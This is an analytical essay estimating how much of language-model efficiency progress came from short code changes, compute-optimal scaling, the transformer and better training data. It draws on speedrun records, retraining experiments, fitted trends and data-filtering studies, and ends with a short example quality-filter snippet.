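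Karpathy's nanochat tests some of the same ideas on a model as capable as the full GPT-2. Its target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combined measure of 22 reasoning and knowledge tests, rather than a loss. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, a $73 nanochat run beat GPT-2's CORE score after 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips.

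Nanochat as a whole is a long program, with about 8,000 lines when Karpathy released it in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). At that time, a 12-hour run on the same type of machine slightly outperformed GPT-2. Less than four months later, a run a quarter as long was enough to do so. Karpathy took many of the later improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, which is further evidence that some of the speedrun's edits work on larger models and for a different target.

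In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without giving each a number. The factors that Byrnes guessed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divide the gain like this:

| Source | Factor | Share of gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Systems optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
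| Better data | 8 | 33% |

A proper test of this split would train today's model on GPT-2's data, and the 2019 model on today's data, and compare the costs.

The hardware factor is the easiest to check. Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell about elevenfold between the TPU v3 and the H100, nearly twice Byrnes's figure of 6. But the H100 speed in that calculation, 1,979 trillion operations per second, is the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers. The peak for the 16-bit numbers more common in training is about half as high, which lowers the factor to 5.5, close to Byrnes's figure.

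The data factor is harder to estimate. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the full GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion training tokens, compared with his estimate of about 100 billion for the original. Gundlach notes that the original probably passed through the same text about ten times, so part of this saving came from using fresh text instead of repeats. The new text was also educational material, which may be unusually close to what HellaSwag tests. Gundlach suspects that data quality alone, with the amount of text held constant, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. If the data factor is 3 instead of 8, and the other two factors are right, the learning algorithm would have to account for a factor of about 13 instead of 5.

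### Can AI agents find these edits?

Each speedrun record comes with code and a description, so researchers can use the series to test AI agents. Zhao, Magka and colleagues made 19 tasks from the first 21 records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). An agent receives the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. If the human entrant cut the time from 20 minutes to 15 and the agent cuts it to 18, the agent has recovered 40% of the gain.

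The team tested four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode for the answer, and 46% with pseudocode, a written description and a short paper. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single type of hint than with none, apparently because it tried complex changes and introduced bugs.

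Stacking changes was harder still. When the best agent had to build each record on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first gain, 20% of the second and none of the third. So even with instructions, a few-line edit can be hard to make if it has to work with everything already in the program.

Newer agents are much better. The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps and focuses on the optimizer. According to its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days. The second-best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 53.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 benchmark, because the agents had far more time and a narrower task. Newer models may also have seen the published records during training.

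In an earlier experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods. They struggled to invent new methods and needed fresh human records to keep improving. But combining known methods is much of what the speedrun rewards, so an agent can make progress there without new ideas.

Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same approach to nanochat. An agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the edit if the loss falls, and repeats. In March 2026 Karpathy ran it for about two days on a model with 12 blocks. It found about 20 improvements, all of which also helped a model with 24 blocks. One added a missing scaling factor to the query-key normalization. Without it, the model had spread attention too evenly.

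Together, the edits cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A few days earlier, Karpathy had cut it from 2.76 hours to 2.02 just by switching to a different training data set.

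## What share of the total gain do short changes explain?

Speedruns show how much a set of code edits can speed up the training of one small model. To find the share of all progress that came from short code changes, we also need the total compute-equivalent gain, which researchers have estimated in two ways. One team fitted a trend to the published results of hundreds of models. Another retrained old and new designs under similar conditions and extrapolated the difference to larger amounts of compute.

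### An eight-month halving time

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues collected test results for over 400 models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had parameter and training token counts. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper.

They started with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let parameters and tokens become more effective every year:

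L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates of progress. If b is 0.69, each token is worth twice as much after a year, so a model trained on 10 billion tokens matches one trained two years earlier on 40 billion. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the tokens every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

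Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 6.1 months. Across the main variants, the median was 7.5 months, which the paper rounds to 8, and the range was about 2 to 22 months. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a narrower range of 5 to 14 months.

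At this rate, the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years. Other papers quote that number for 2012 to 2023, but the calculation starts in 2014, the date of the earliest model with known training compute. Eleven years at the same rate would give about 200,000. The uncertainty in the halving time makes a far larger difference. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months gives a factor of only 30, while one of 2 months gives more than 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of the range, and they point out that no comparison in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

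They estimate that the compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplying this by the gain from algorithms gives a total of 22 billion, and algorithms account for 42% of it on a logarithmic scale. They also calculated Shapley values, which average what each source of progress contributes over every order in which the sources could be added. By this measure, more compute and data explain 60–95% of the improvement in perplexity, and better algorithms explain 5–40%. Algorithms' share was 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 13% between a 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021.

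### Did the best algorithms go with the biggest budgets?

The fitted formula assumes that all developers' methods were equally good in any given year, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how such differences can distort the trend. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons. But the data set records only the amount of text, so the fit credits too much to text and too little to algorithms. The error goes the other way if companies with better methods train on less text. In a simulation with the real data set sizes and dates, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year.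 The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the error. The exponent β for data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The true halving time would then be six years, and the total gain over nine years would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

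This correction is probably much too large, because the two exponents measure different things. The 0.37 describes only the reducible part of the loss, while most of the variants Ho and colleagues tried have no irreducible loss, so their exponent describes the whole loss. Suppose the loss is 2.1 nats, of which 1.8 is irreducible. If more text cuts the remaining 0.3 by 10%, the whole loss falls by only 1.4%, so the exponent for the whole loss is about a seventh of the exponent for the reducible part. But the effect of a year's progress shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of that effect to the exponent hardly changes. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that including an irreducible loss made no practical difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons.

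The selection problem remains, and nobody knows whether it raises or lowers the result. It affects nearly every estimate based on published models. Epoch AI compiled several of these estimates, which range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year when their error ranges are included.

### Retraining the old designs

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues compared three designs on web text:

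- The "modern" transformer has pre-norm with RMSNorm, rotary embeddings, SwiGLU and a cosine learning-rate schedule.
- The "retro" transformer approximates the 2017 design, with post-norm, LayerNorm, sine-and-cosine positions and the old schedule, in which the learning rate falls with the square root of the number of updates. Its feed-forward layer uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.
- The LSTM has one layer, and most of its settings come from the tuned LSTMs that Melis and colleagues published in 2017.

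The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, the team searched for the best learning rate at 11 widths and fitted a formula to the results, so it didn't train the older designs with learning rates chosen for the modern one. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

The experiment on single changes started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reverted one part at a time. It compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with that loss has a perplexity of 200 and still predicts text very poorly. For comparison, the NanoGPT speedrun's target is 3.28 nats.

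| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm | 1.87 |
| Sines and cosines to rotary embeddings | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules to cosine | under 1.05 |
| Product of the individual gains | 3.55 |
| All of them together | 1.33 |

(The retro transformer keeps the AdamW optimizer. In a separate test, replacing carefully tuned SGD with AdamW was worth a factor of 1.67.)

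The combined gain is much smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does more harm in an otherwise modern model than it did in its original design, where the other parts suited it, so testing one part at a time exaggerates each gain. The same thing happened when they compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, where the individual gains multiply to 21.7 but the measured difference was a factor of 7.9.

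The size of this shortfall depends on how they measured it. The 1.33 comes from smooth curves fitted to models of all sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, not far below the product, 3.55. It was 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. So these experiments show that the gains overlap, but the value of the four edits remains uncertain by a factor of two.

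### From small models to a 2023 budget

The LSTM fell further behind as the models grew. At a loss of 5.3 nats, it needed between 6 and 8 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and at 4.4 nats about 26 times as much. The fitted curves for the reducible loss, with C for training compute, are:

retro transformer: 74.9 / C^0.089

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093, close to the retro transformer's, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the four edits as constant. But the LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. Each time the retro transformer's compute grows tenfold, its advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles.

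They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their typical budget for 2023. At that budget, the retro transformer's reducible loss would be 0.81 nats. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it, or 1,400 times as much. Early transformers that followed the rule of Kaplan and colleagues would have been 3.7 times less efficient at this budget, which reduces the first step, from the LSTM to an early transformer, to a factor of about 380. The paper's own figure is 352, and rounding in the published exponents probably explains the difference.

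The whole gain up to 2023 then has three parts:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (compute-optimal data scaling) × 2.6 (the rest) ≈ 3,360

The factor of 2.6 seems to combine a factor of 1.33 for the four edits with a factor of 2 for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from other papers because mixtures of experts are hard to train at such small sizes.

The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract they presented at ICML 2026 still has that figure. The current total of 3,360 is about a seventh of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, although both estimates have very wide margins of error.

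### Dividing the gain

Because these factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the total. A factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 2 is one, so if a change worth 8 and a change worth 2 are combined, they account for three quarters and one quarter of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues' factors give these shares:

| Part | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
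| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Compute-optimal data scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Later changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Increases in training compute also contributed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, or about 4,750 over the six years from 2017 to 2023. The base-10 logarithm of 4,750 is 3.68, and adding the 3.53 for algorithms gives 7.21 for the combined growth. The later changes account for 0.41 of the 7.21, or 6%.

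The answer therefore depends mostly on which changes count as short:

| Counted as short code changes | Share of the algorithmic gain | Share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes only | 12% | 6% |
| Also compute-optimal data scaling | 28% | 14% |
| Also the transformer | 100% | 49% |

These percentages are calculated from the factors above, and nobody has measured them directly. The choice of growth rate makes little difference to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth at about a factor of 5 a year for the models trained with the most compute, and using that rate lowers the 6% to 5%.

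The first row overstates the contribution of short changes, because most of the 2.6 comes from mixture of experts, which needs far more software than its short routing rule. Without mixture of experts, the four edits account for 4% of the algorithmic gain and 2% of the combined growth.

A larger share for compute-optimal data scaling means a smaller share for the transformer. The experiments imply a factor of about 1,300 between the LSTM and a compute-optimal retro transformer, and the 3.7 only determines how to split that factor between the two changes. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give 2.4 instead of 3.7, which lowers the 28% in the second row to 23% and leaves the total unchanged.

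The later changes make up a small share of the logarithmic gain only because the other factors are so large. Without these changes, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost $260 million to reach the same loss.

Two other studies give somewhat higher shares for progress among transformers. In Ho and colleagues' Shapley analysis, better algorithms account for 13% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to Gopher. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers were worth a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, the shared improvements account for 19% of the product of these two factors. Both studies cover all kinds of improvement in method, whatever the length of the code, and the first also includes better data, so it makes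 sense that their figures are above 6%.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Much of the transformer's 72% came years after the code change. When the transformer appeared, typical compute budgets were about 4,750 times smaller than in 2023. According to the fitted curves, the retro transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 86-fold at that earlier budget and 1,400-fold by 2023. This 16-fold increase required more compute but no new code.

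That factor of 16 required both algorithms and compute, so it is hard to attribute to either one. If we count it as compute, the algorithmic share of the combined growth falls from 49% to 32%. The share of the later changes stays at 6%, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those changes as the same at every scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Compared with LSTMs trained to the same loss, these models become 63% more efficient every year. But they are always twice as efficient as modern transformers without experts, so their yearly progress against that reference is zero.

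This could explain why Ho and colleagues found steady progress. They also estimated the transformer's gain separately, at a factor of 9.6, far below the 1,300 that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply. (Gundlach and colleagues compare their results with a factor of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but it seems to be the 61 from an earlier study of translation models, which Ho and colleagues only cite.) On a logarithmic scale, 9.6 is 23% of the 22,000-fold total. Compute-optimal data scaling, at a factor of 2 to 4, adds 7–14%, which leaves about two thirds of the total for everything else. If all of that came from short code changes, they would be the main source of algorithmic progress.

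But their formula for the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the formula can't capture the extra gain. Compute budgets rose every year, so the fit would attribute that gain to the passage of time, and it would look like a series of new inventions. So 12% and two thirds can both be reasonable readings of the evidence, and the main disagreement is over whether the LSTM's curve is flatter than the transformer's.

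Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to calculate how much progress would have occurred if compute had stayed the same. By 2025, efficiency had improved 21,400-fold over the LSTM, but at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs it would have improved only 155-fold. With constant compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 or so, and most of the gain would have come from the switch to the transformer.

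### How far can the small experiments be trusted?

Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, according to Epoch AI. The 2023 budget is five orders of magnitude above that figure, and the compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 transformer is more than eight orders of magnitude above it. Epoch AI points out that the transformer's growing advantage might hold only over a certain range of compute.

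The team tested how much the total depends on the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the modern transformer's, which is only 0.026. When they changed the gap by 25% in either direction and kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve at a measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but some of those curves no longer agree with the experiments.

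The shares vary much less than the total because they are calculated from logarithms, which compress large numbers. If the later changes are worth a factor of 2.6, they account for 15% of a 485-fold total gain and 9% of a 35,860-fold one.

The total also depends on which model gets the 2023 budget. The 1,400 is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. If we instead train the LSTM with that budget, the same curves imply that the transformer would need only about 1/230 of the compute to match it. The factor is smaller because the comparison takes place at a higher loss, where the two designs are closer. With the later changes included, the total is then about 600 instead of 3,360, and their share of it is 15%.

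The LSTM may also have been weaker than necessary. It had a single layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at every size, but deeper LSTMs might still do better with much more compute. The researchers also calculated the LSTM's gradients over only 32 tokens at a time, although the training sequences were 128 tokens long.

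Melis and colleagues had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit memorization. When the team turned it off, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9 nats, which on the fitted LSTM curve is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so the team allows that a thorough search could narrow the gap or change the slope.

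Later designs suggest that the LSTM had room to improve. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernized LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at equal compute. The factor of 352 therefore applies to the LSTM of 2017, and not necessarily to every network that reads text token by token. Without the transformer, researchers would probably have kept improving the LSTM, and part of the 72% would have come from those improvements.

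We can also calculate the share at the size of the models in the experiments, which requires no extrapolation. On a logarithmic scale, the four edits accounted for 14% of the gain using the fitted curves (a factor of 1.33 out of 7.9) and 56% using individual training runs (2.7 out of 5.9). Short edits may therefore have mattered more than the switch to the transformer for very small models. The 12% figure applies to models with a 2023 budget and depends on the LSTM's flatter curve.

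### Changes the estimate leaves out

The factor of 2.6 covers only a few of developers' changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises the estimated gain from mixture of experts from a factor of 2 to perhaps 3, and adds another factor of 2 for methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't consider. It concludes that, excluding better hyperparameters, learning algorithms have improved by less than a factor of 10 since the transformer. That estimate runs to early 2026, so it includes some changes made after 2023.

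The gain from mixture of experts is the largest uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The Ant Group study predicted a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs, and the other estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰.

The following table repeats the calculation with different values for the later changes. The factors for the transformer and compute-optimal data scaling stay the same:

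| Assumption | Factor for later changes | Share of the algorithmic gain | Share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' estimate | 2.6 | 12% | 6% |
| Four edits measured on individual runs | 5.4 | 19% | 10% |
| Mixture of experts worth 7 | 9.3 | 24% | 12% |
| Upper limit in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 10 | 24% | 13% |
| Mixture of experts worth 20 | 27 | 31% | 17% |

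The increase in the two rows with larger gains from experts doesn't come from short edits. The 19% in the second row is therefore a better guide to the largest share that short changes alone could explain, though even that row includes a factor of 2 for experts.

Some omitted changes have no agreed estimate of their effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which inefficient tokenization raised training costs by 68%, but they omit tokenization because few studies compare tokenizers on equal terms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 68% seems to come from using a tokenizer built for English on text in several languages, a mistake few developers would make. Changes that made long texts practical, such as grouped-query attention and YaRN, are also missing, and they would hardly show up in experiments with sequences of 128 tokens.

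The total from Ho and colleagues gives a rough limit on how much the omitted changes could add. If the true gain was 22,000, a factor of about 6.5 is missing from the 3,360. If all of that came from short code changes, such changes would be worth a factor of 17 in total, including the 2.6, or 28% of the algorithmic gain. The real share is probably lower, since some of the missing factor must come from better training data, which Ho and colleagues couldn't separate from better algorithms.

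## How much of the gain came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained every design on the same web text, so their factors exclude gains from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a larger total that may include those gains but doesn't report them separately, so the gap between the two totals is a poor measure of what better data contributed.

### Millidge's argument

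Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that forecasters should divide progress among compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Millidge thinks few algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on having good problems. Query-key normalization, finer-grained experts and Muon are minor by comparison.

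As one example, Millidge compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages with little filtering. Qwen3 also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests used to compare models. Llama 2 may know more about obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, which those tests don't cover.

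This example doesn't separate data quality from quantity, because Qwen3's data set is also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute. Other comparisons between finished models are just as hard to interpret. Under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter pointed out that Gopher matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better methods at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as in the Pile, the public collection used for the other two.

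Millidge offered the argument as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed a test. Researchers could train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, and see whether changing the recipe or the data matters more.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) described a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text collection, or corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the later ones add rotary embeddings, RMSNorm, gated layers, query-key normalization and better optimizer settings. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger. Recent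 corpora like it start from a crawl of the whole web, and their developers may train a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget, they tried several model sizes for each combination and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best size. That loss can't be used to rank the corpora, because some text is easier to predict, so they scored the models on OLMES, ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo 2, has used the same benchmarks to rank 25 data sets by training small models on them.

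At the largest budget, the change of corpus was worth a factor of 12.0 and the change of recipe a factor of 3.7:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

(The last figure is 1.57 multiplied by itself six times.)

If Patel and Han measured each separate gain from the 2019 starting point, data's share of the total depends heavily on which change is counted first. The new corpus alone gave a factor of 12.0 and the new recipe alone gave 3.7. These multiply to 44, but both changes together gave only 15. If the corpus is changed first, the recipe then multiplies the gain by only 1.25, and data's share is 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe is changed first, the corpus then multiplies the gain by 4, and data's share is 52%. Comparing the two separate factors on the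 same scale would put data's share at about two thirds.

Patel and Han nevertheless call the two effects mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted a simple formula to the benchmark scores:

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus

The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise and any interaction between recipes and corpora, which can't be separated with only one run per combination. Nearly additive scores don't guarantee that compute gains multiply. To show a 44-fold gain, the 2025 combination would have to match the 2019 score with about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with around 40 million parameters, which would probably score little better than chance on many of the questions.

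### What small models can't show

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They argue that this work mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping gradients stable and saving memory and time. At 20 tokens per parameter, their largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. A model of that size has few of the problems that normalizing queries and keys fixes. Grouped-query attention shows no benefit in their comparison either, because it saves memory when a model generates text.

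The recipes' measured gains also exclude better tokenizers and methods for long texts, because all the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han searched for good peak learning rates at five combinations of model size and training length and used a fitted formula for the rest. For OLMo 2, they used suitable settings that its developers had published. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. The NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on educational web text.

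The recipe gain of 1.24 times a year is also well below Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which came from the NanoGPT speedrun with data and model size held constant. Over six years, those rates compound to about 3.6 times and 17 times. Each change probably helps more in the speedrun because entrants tune all their changes together for one model, while a published recipe may be tested at a size its developers never used.

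These small training budgets also hide the benefit of newer datasets being larger. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, so a model that trains on 5.8 billion never runs out. Llama 3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have needed about 1,700 passes through it. The factor of 12 therefore mainly measures how useful each token is.

### Gains that depend on the test

DataComp-LM, a public testbed from 2024, isolates the effect of data by keeping the training code fixed. Researchers start from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compete only on which text they select. DataComp-LM found that a classifier trained to pick out high-quality pages was the key to a good corpus.

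Which data counts as "high quality" depends heavily on what the benchmarks test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple ranked web pages by their similarity to example questions from ten benchmarks and kept the top 10% of tokens. They fitted scaling laws to over 500 models and found that this selection was worth a factor of 4.7 over a pool with only light filtering, and 1.8 over DataComp-LM's classifier on the same pool. The classifier alone was therefore worth a factor of about 2.6.

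They also trained models with 7 billion parameters on pages selected to resemble a single benchmark. These are some of the scores:

| Pages selected to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for everyday passages) | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

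MMLU questions have four possible answers, so 28.7 is barely better than guessing. The HellaSwag pages would look like the best data available to someone who tested only on HellaSwag, but like bad data to someone who tested only on MMLU. Even with pages chosen for all ten benchmarks, the gain over no further filtering ranged from 1.8 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions. In longer runs, this selection scored higher than DataComp-LM's classifier on the ten target benchmarks (66.5 to 64.8) but lower on 39 others (44.2 to 46.3).

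*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared four corpora, including OpenWebText, using models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. Models tended to score higher on benchmarks when the word frequencies in their training corpus were closer to those in the benchmarks.

Some of Patel and Han's factor of 12 may therefore come from newer corpora being closer to OLMES. Closeness to OLMES could also explain why the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText in their experiment, despite being newer and larger. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including patents, computer code and parliamentary proceedings, and Patel and Han suspect that many of these help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a programming test, the Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText.

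### Why loss can hide a data gain

Studies that measure progress by loss on a fixed text find much less room for data than studies that use benchmarks. Suppose that 5% of the test text is explanatory writing of the kind that helps with exam questions, and the other 95% is ordinary web text. A developer switches to a corpus with more explanations. The loss falls by 0.20 nats on the explanatory part and rises by 0.01 on the rest:

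change in average loss = 0.05 × (−0.20) + 0.95 × 0.01 = −0.0005

A researcher who looks only at the average would see no gain. The new corpus could look several times as efficient on a science benchmark, because the benchmark tests only the part that improved.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites Saada and colleagues (2025) as finding that filtering with a quality classifier may improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss, even on "high-quality" text. Byrnes similarly argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data improves performance on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not perplexity. So Gundlach and colleagues can be right that a few changes to architecture and scaling explain most of the fall in loss, while Millidge is right about what drove benchmark scores.

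Epoch AI suggests that better data helps explain why estimates of software progress are so high. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. It is hard to believe that the differences between their designs account for a gain that large. However, Epoch AI isn't sure that data explains the rest, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

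### Does filtering still help large models?

Patel and Han think curation may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. They add that a developer who filters aggressively has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which they say works worse than using a larger, less selective corpus.

The Apple team's scaling laws support a weaker version of this. The best strategy was to keep the top 3% of tokens at a compute budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³, so filtering still helped at the larger budget.

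Mohri and colleagues tested training without a filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes for many passes. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions seemed likely to stay better than the unfiltered text however long it trained. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss after enough training. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, perhaps because words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

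The compute at which the filter stops helping rises steeply with the size of the corpus. For all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues put it at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable. They also measured loss, and if filters help benchmark scores more than loss, the benefit for benchmarks may last longer. The gain from filtering seems to shrink with compute, unlike the gain from compute-optimal data scaling, which grows, but filtering should remain useful for some time.

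Repeating text is also less harmful than Patel and Han suggest, at least up to a point. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that ten passes through DataComp-LM's filtered corpus can beat one pass through the ten-times-larger corpus it came from. This required adjusting the training settings, such as using stronger weight decay.

### Is a filter a short code change?

The simplest filters take one line of code. A common one keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight that includes "the" and "of". In Mohri and colleagues' sample, this filter removed half the tokens.

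A quality classifier takes only a little more code. DataComp-LM's uses fastText, an open program that learns from labelled examples. With two labels, it in effect gives each word a number, averages the numbers over the page, and turns the average into a probability with the sigmoid function. Suppose it has learned 1 for "plants", 1 for "light", 2 for "because", −2 for "click", −4 for "casino" and −3 for "bonus". A page with the first three words averages 1.33 and gets a probability of 0.79. A page with the last three averages −3 and gets 0.05. The whole filter could look like this:

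```
clf = fasttext.train_supervised("labelled_pages.txt")

def quality(page):
    label, prob = clf.predict(page.replace("\n", " "))
    return prob[0] if label[0] == "__label__good" else 1 - prob[0]

cutoff = np.quantile([quality(page) for page in sample], 0.9)
kept = [page for page in pages if quality(page) >= cutoff]
```

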